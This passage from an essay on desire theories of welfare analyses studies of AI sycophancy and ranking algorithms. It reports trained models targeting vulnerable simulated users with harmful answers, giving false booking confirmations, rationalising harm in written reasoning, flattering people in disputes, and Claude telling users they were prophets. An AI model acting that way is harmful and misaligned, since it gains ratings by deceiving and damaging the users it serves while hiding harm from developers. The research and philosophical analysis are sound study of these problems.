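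The smoker is a harder case. On the simple theory, someone who acquires a craving and satisfies it gains something, as Parfit's addict does each morning. A desire theorist can still say that starting to smoke is bad for the smoker overall if the resulting illness will frustrate enough of his other desires. She can also appeal to his present wish not to become a smoker, if he has one.

Williams and colleagues also tried making only 2 per cent of the simulated users reward harmful encouragement. If 98 of 100 users approve of sound advice and 2 approve of harmful encouragement, a model that gives everyone sound advice earns 98 thumbs-ups, but a model that can tell the groups apart can earn all 100. The trained model learned to tell them apart from clues in the users' backgrounds, and it gave harmful answers to the vulnerable users while treating the others properly. A high average rating can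 therefore conceal serious harm to a few people. Standard tests for flattery and offensive language also failed to detect the change.

The remedies worked only partly. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour made little difference in the conversations about temptation, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. When a second model filtered out harmful conversations about bookings, the first model stopped giving false confirmations but steered more users away from booking. Williams and colleagues also had some trained models write out their reasoning before answering. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful answers by appealing to the user's well-being. This written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at an answer, but a developer can't take it as evidence that the answer is good for the user.

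No real people took part, so the experiment shows what training can do if some users rate answers in these ways, but not how many users do. Williams and colleagues admit that the smoking scenario was unrealistic because the simulated users had a good experience whenever they took the harmful option.

### Advice that takes the user's side

People seem to give higher ratings to a chatbot that agrees with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on advice about personal disputes. In the first, 804 participants imagined being someone whom readers of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong, and read an AI-generated reply that either took this person's side or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 participants discussed a dispute from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that had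 been instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

Participants then rated how far they had been in the right and how good the AI's responses were. They also rated whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves, and the researchers combined these three answers into a measure of willingness to repair the relationship. The table compares the average ratings of participants who did and did not receive flattering advice.

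| Effect of flattering advice | Imagined dispute | Participant's own dispute |
|---|---:|---:|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the responses | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |

People often ask for advice because they want an outside opinion. Participants described the flattering AI as "objective" and "fair" about as often as others described the critical one that way, although the flattering AI's answers were less likely to mention the other person in the dispute. Some may have approved of it because they mistook flattery for impartial judgment. If so, their approval was ill-informed. An actualist desire theory can then explain what was wrong with the advice, because these participants wanted an honest opinion and did not get one.

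The advice may frustrate other desires too. Suppose a woman has quarrelled with her sister. She wants to hear that she was right, with an intensity of 3, and she wants to be close to her sister again, with an intensity of 8. If a chatbot takes her side and she never apologises, she may score 3 − 8 = −5. If it tells her that she was unfair and her apology mends things, she scores −3 + 8 = +5. She might still give the first chatbot the higher rating, because she rates it before she learns what happens with her sister. The desire theorist can recommend the second chatbot without claiming that reconciliation is worth more than pride, because the woman wants reconciliation more.

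Cheng and colleagues did not ask whether participants wanted to be reconciled, or find out whether anyone apologised. They chose ambiguous kinds of dispute for the second experiment, so some participants were presumably in the right and had little to gain from apologising. An apology may also mainly benefit the other person. So participants who were less willing to repair a relationship were not necessarily worse off. The comparison chatbot also had instructions to treat participants' behaviour as unacceptable, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite, rather than from flattery making them less so.

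A later experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart also included an ordinary chatbot. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose AI that agrees with them"), reports that 438 participants discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with no special instructions. People liked the affirming chatbot more, enjoyed talking to it more and were more eager to use it again. Those who used the challenging one felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer and more developed replies. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the affirming one, which suggests that the flattery in these experiments is not unusual.

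On a desire theory, whether the challenging chatbot was better for people depends on what they wanted from it. Someone trying to understand why her relationships fail would probably benefit more from being challenged. But a person whose partner left her that morning may want only comfort. If she knows she is getting comfort and not an assessment, her high rating may be a good guide to what benefits her.

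Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a longer version of their study in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. They found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, telling participants that a reply came from an AI did not reduce its effect, and neither did a more neutral tone. So knowing that an AI wrote the advice is apparently not enough information for an idealised desire theory. A user might benefit more from knowing that the same AI would have defended her if she had done the opposite.

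The problem can be reduced. Lee mentions a simulation at Georgia Tech in which a single instruction not to simply agree cut the number of replies that went along with delusions by 73.8 per cent. ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* reports that when the *Science* paper came out, Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their own recent work on reducing sycophancy. But a company that makes its chatbot less agreeable may get lower ratings from some users.

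### Conversations that people rated highly

In *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues 2026), researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere looked for similar patterns in ordinary use. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from about a week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give someone false beliefs about reality, or in which someone let Claude make value judgments for her, or do things that should express her own values, such as writing a message to end a relationship. They call this "disempowerment potential" because they usually couldn't tell whether any harm had followed.

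Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of some kind.

To see how users rated such conversations, Sharma and colleagues classified a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds, and to those in which they had apparently come to believe something false and acted on it. But ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values. Some of these users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote for them and regretted it at once, typically with remarks like "it wasn't me".

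The people with false beliefs resemble the woman whose friends deceive her. Claude had assured some of them that they were prophets or that intelligence agencies were following them. A man who wants to be a prophet, and wrongly believes he is one, does not have what he wants. If he ends a friendship because of his belief, he may lose something else he wants without realising why. Most of these users expressed no regret, so a developer who waited for complaints would miss most of these cases.

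The people who regretted their messages had wanted to send something effective, but this desire conflicted with their desires to speak for themselves and stay on good terms with the recipient. On a theory that requires concurrence, the message did not benefit someone who stopped wanting to send it as soon as she had sent it.

The low ratings in these cases are less informative than they seem, because regret was one of the signs that Sharma and colleagues used to identify the cases. The high ratings elsewhere could have several explanations. Each rating covered a whole conversation, so a lonely user might have given a high rating out of gratitude for the company, without caring about the advice. Nobody knows how any of the users would have rated different answers. Sharma and colleagues also allow that people may have a lasting desire to defer to someone else, in which case their approval would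 not be a momentary lapse.

A separate test suggests that training on human preferences need not make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers and generated 32 answers to each. Selecting the answers that scored highest on a reward model trained to favour helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common. Raw user ratings seemed to favour such answers, whereas the reward model neither favoured nor penalised them much. They add that developers now often train models partly on examples generated from written principles, though human feedback is still central.

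Their standard for judging conversations is close to an idealised desire theory. They ask whether a person's beliefs are accurate and whether her judgments and actions fit her own values, which they think she must discover for herself. They do not ask whether those values are worth having, except that they left out conversations in which users showed malicious intent, because they think a chatbot should not empower people to do harm. Like Harsanyi's exclusion of antisocial preferences, this is a rule about how to treat malicious people, not a claim about their welfare.

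### What people look at and what they want to see

Social media companies can learn about users without asking for ratings. In April 2023, Twitter chose which posts to show someone by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post or spending at least two minutes on it. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared these choices with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, and the ten most recent posts from accounts that user followed. Participants said how each post made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

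Overall, participants slightly preferred the posts the algorithm chose, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they valued its political posts less than recent political posts from accounts they followed, by 0.18 standard deviations. The political posts it chose were much angrier (by 0.75) and made readers angrier (by 0.37). Yet Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm chose their posts.

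Heathwood's distinction between two senses of "want" helps explain this. A man who replies to every infuriating post is disposed to reply, but the posts may not attract him. If he keeps replying when he would rather be reading about football, he is a little like Quinn's man with the radios. If he replies because he thinks someone should correct the record, he is more like the man who visits his depressed acquaintance with a sinking heart. Twitter would record the same engagement in both cases. He need not gain anything by replying in either case, so a desire theorist can criticise the algorithm without saying that football is a better subject than politics.

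Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's posts, about twenty, by whether the person wanted to see more like them. The ten highest-ranked posts were less angry and less partisan than those the algorithm had chosen, and they made readers happier. They also contained less hostility towards the reader's own political side, but hostility towards the other side was about as common as before.

This result is harder for a desire theorist to criticise on the reader's behalf. A reader who calmly says he wants to see attacks on his opponents, and enjoys them, may have no other desire that the attacks frustrate. The theorist could object that the attacks are bad for his opponents or for democracy. To say that they are bad for him, she has to find something else he wants that they damage, such as his friendship with a neighbour who votes differently. Anyone who thinks the attacks do him no good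 even if they damage nothing he cares about is appealing to a standard of worth.

The evidence about re-ranking is limited because the algorithm had chosen about half of the available posts. With more to choose from, participants might have picked polite posts from the other side. Participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users generally. Wanting to see a post seems to be better evidence that seeing it makes someone better off than time spent looking at it, but it isn't proof.

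### A contented user with a strange aim

Suppose Rawls's grass counter asks a chatbot to find him new lawns. A sycophantic chatbot might tell him that botanists worldwide need his figures. If he counted in order to be useful, this lie would harm him as a false booking harms a traveller. But he counts because he enjoys it, so he could hear the truth from a candid chatbot and go on counting. He would give its list of lawns a thumbs-up and still be pleased with it a year later.

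None of these studies includes anyone like the grass counter, who is well informed, has no conflicting aims and is content with his strange one. Including him would not settle whether counting is good for him, because Heathwood and his critics would all expect him to give high ratings, spend long hours on the lawn and express no regret. By Sharma and colleagues' standard, he would presumably count as empowered, since he knows the facts and acts on what he cares about. Heathwood would agree that the chatbot had done the grass counter good, but a strict hybrid theorist would say that it had only helped him to get something not worth wanting.

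The nearest real examples may be some users in Sharma and colleagues' study who addressed Claude as "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Sharma and colleagues do not treat deference as harmful in itself, since adults sometimes choose to give others authority over them. Some of these users wrote that they could not live without their master, which suggests dependence or distress. Others may have understood what a chatbot is and enjoyed the arrangement. Interviews could help tell these groups apart. If some users in the second group had no other aims that their obedience frustrated, a desire theorist would have to say that obeying a chatbot was good for them. Many people would find that as hard to believe as Rawls's verdict on the grass counter.
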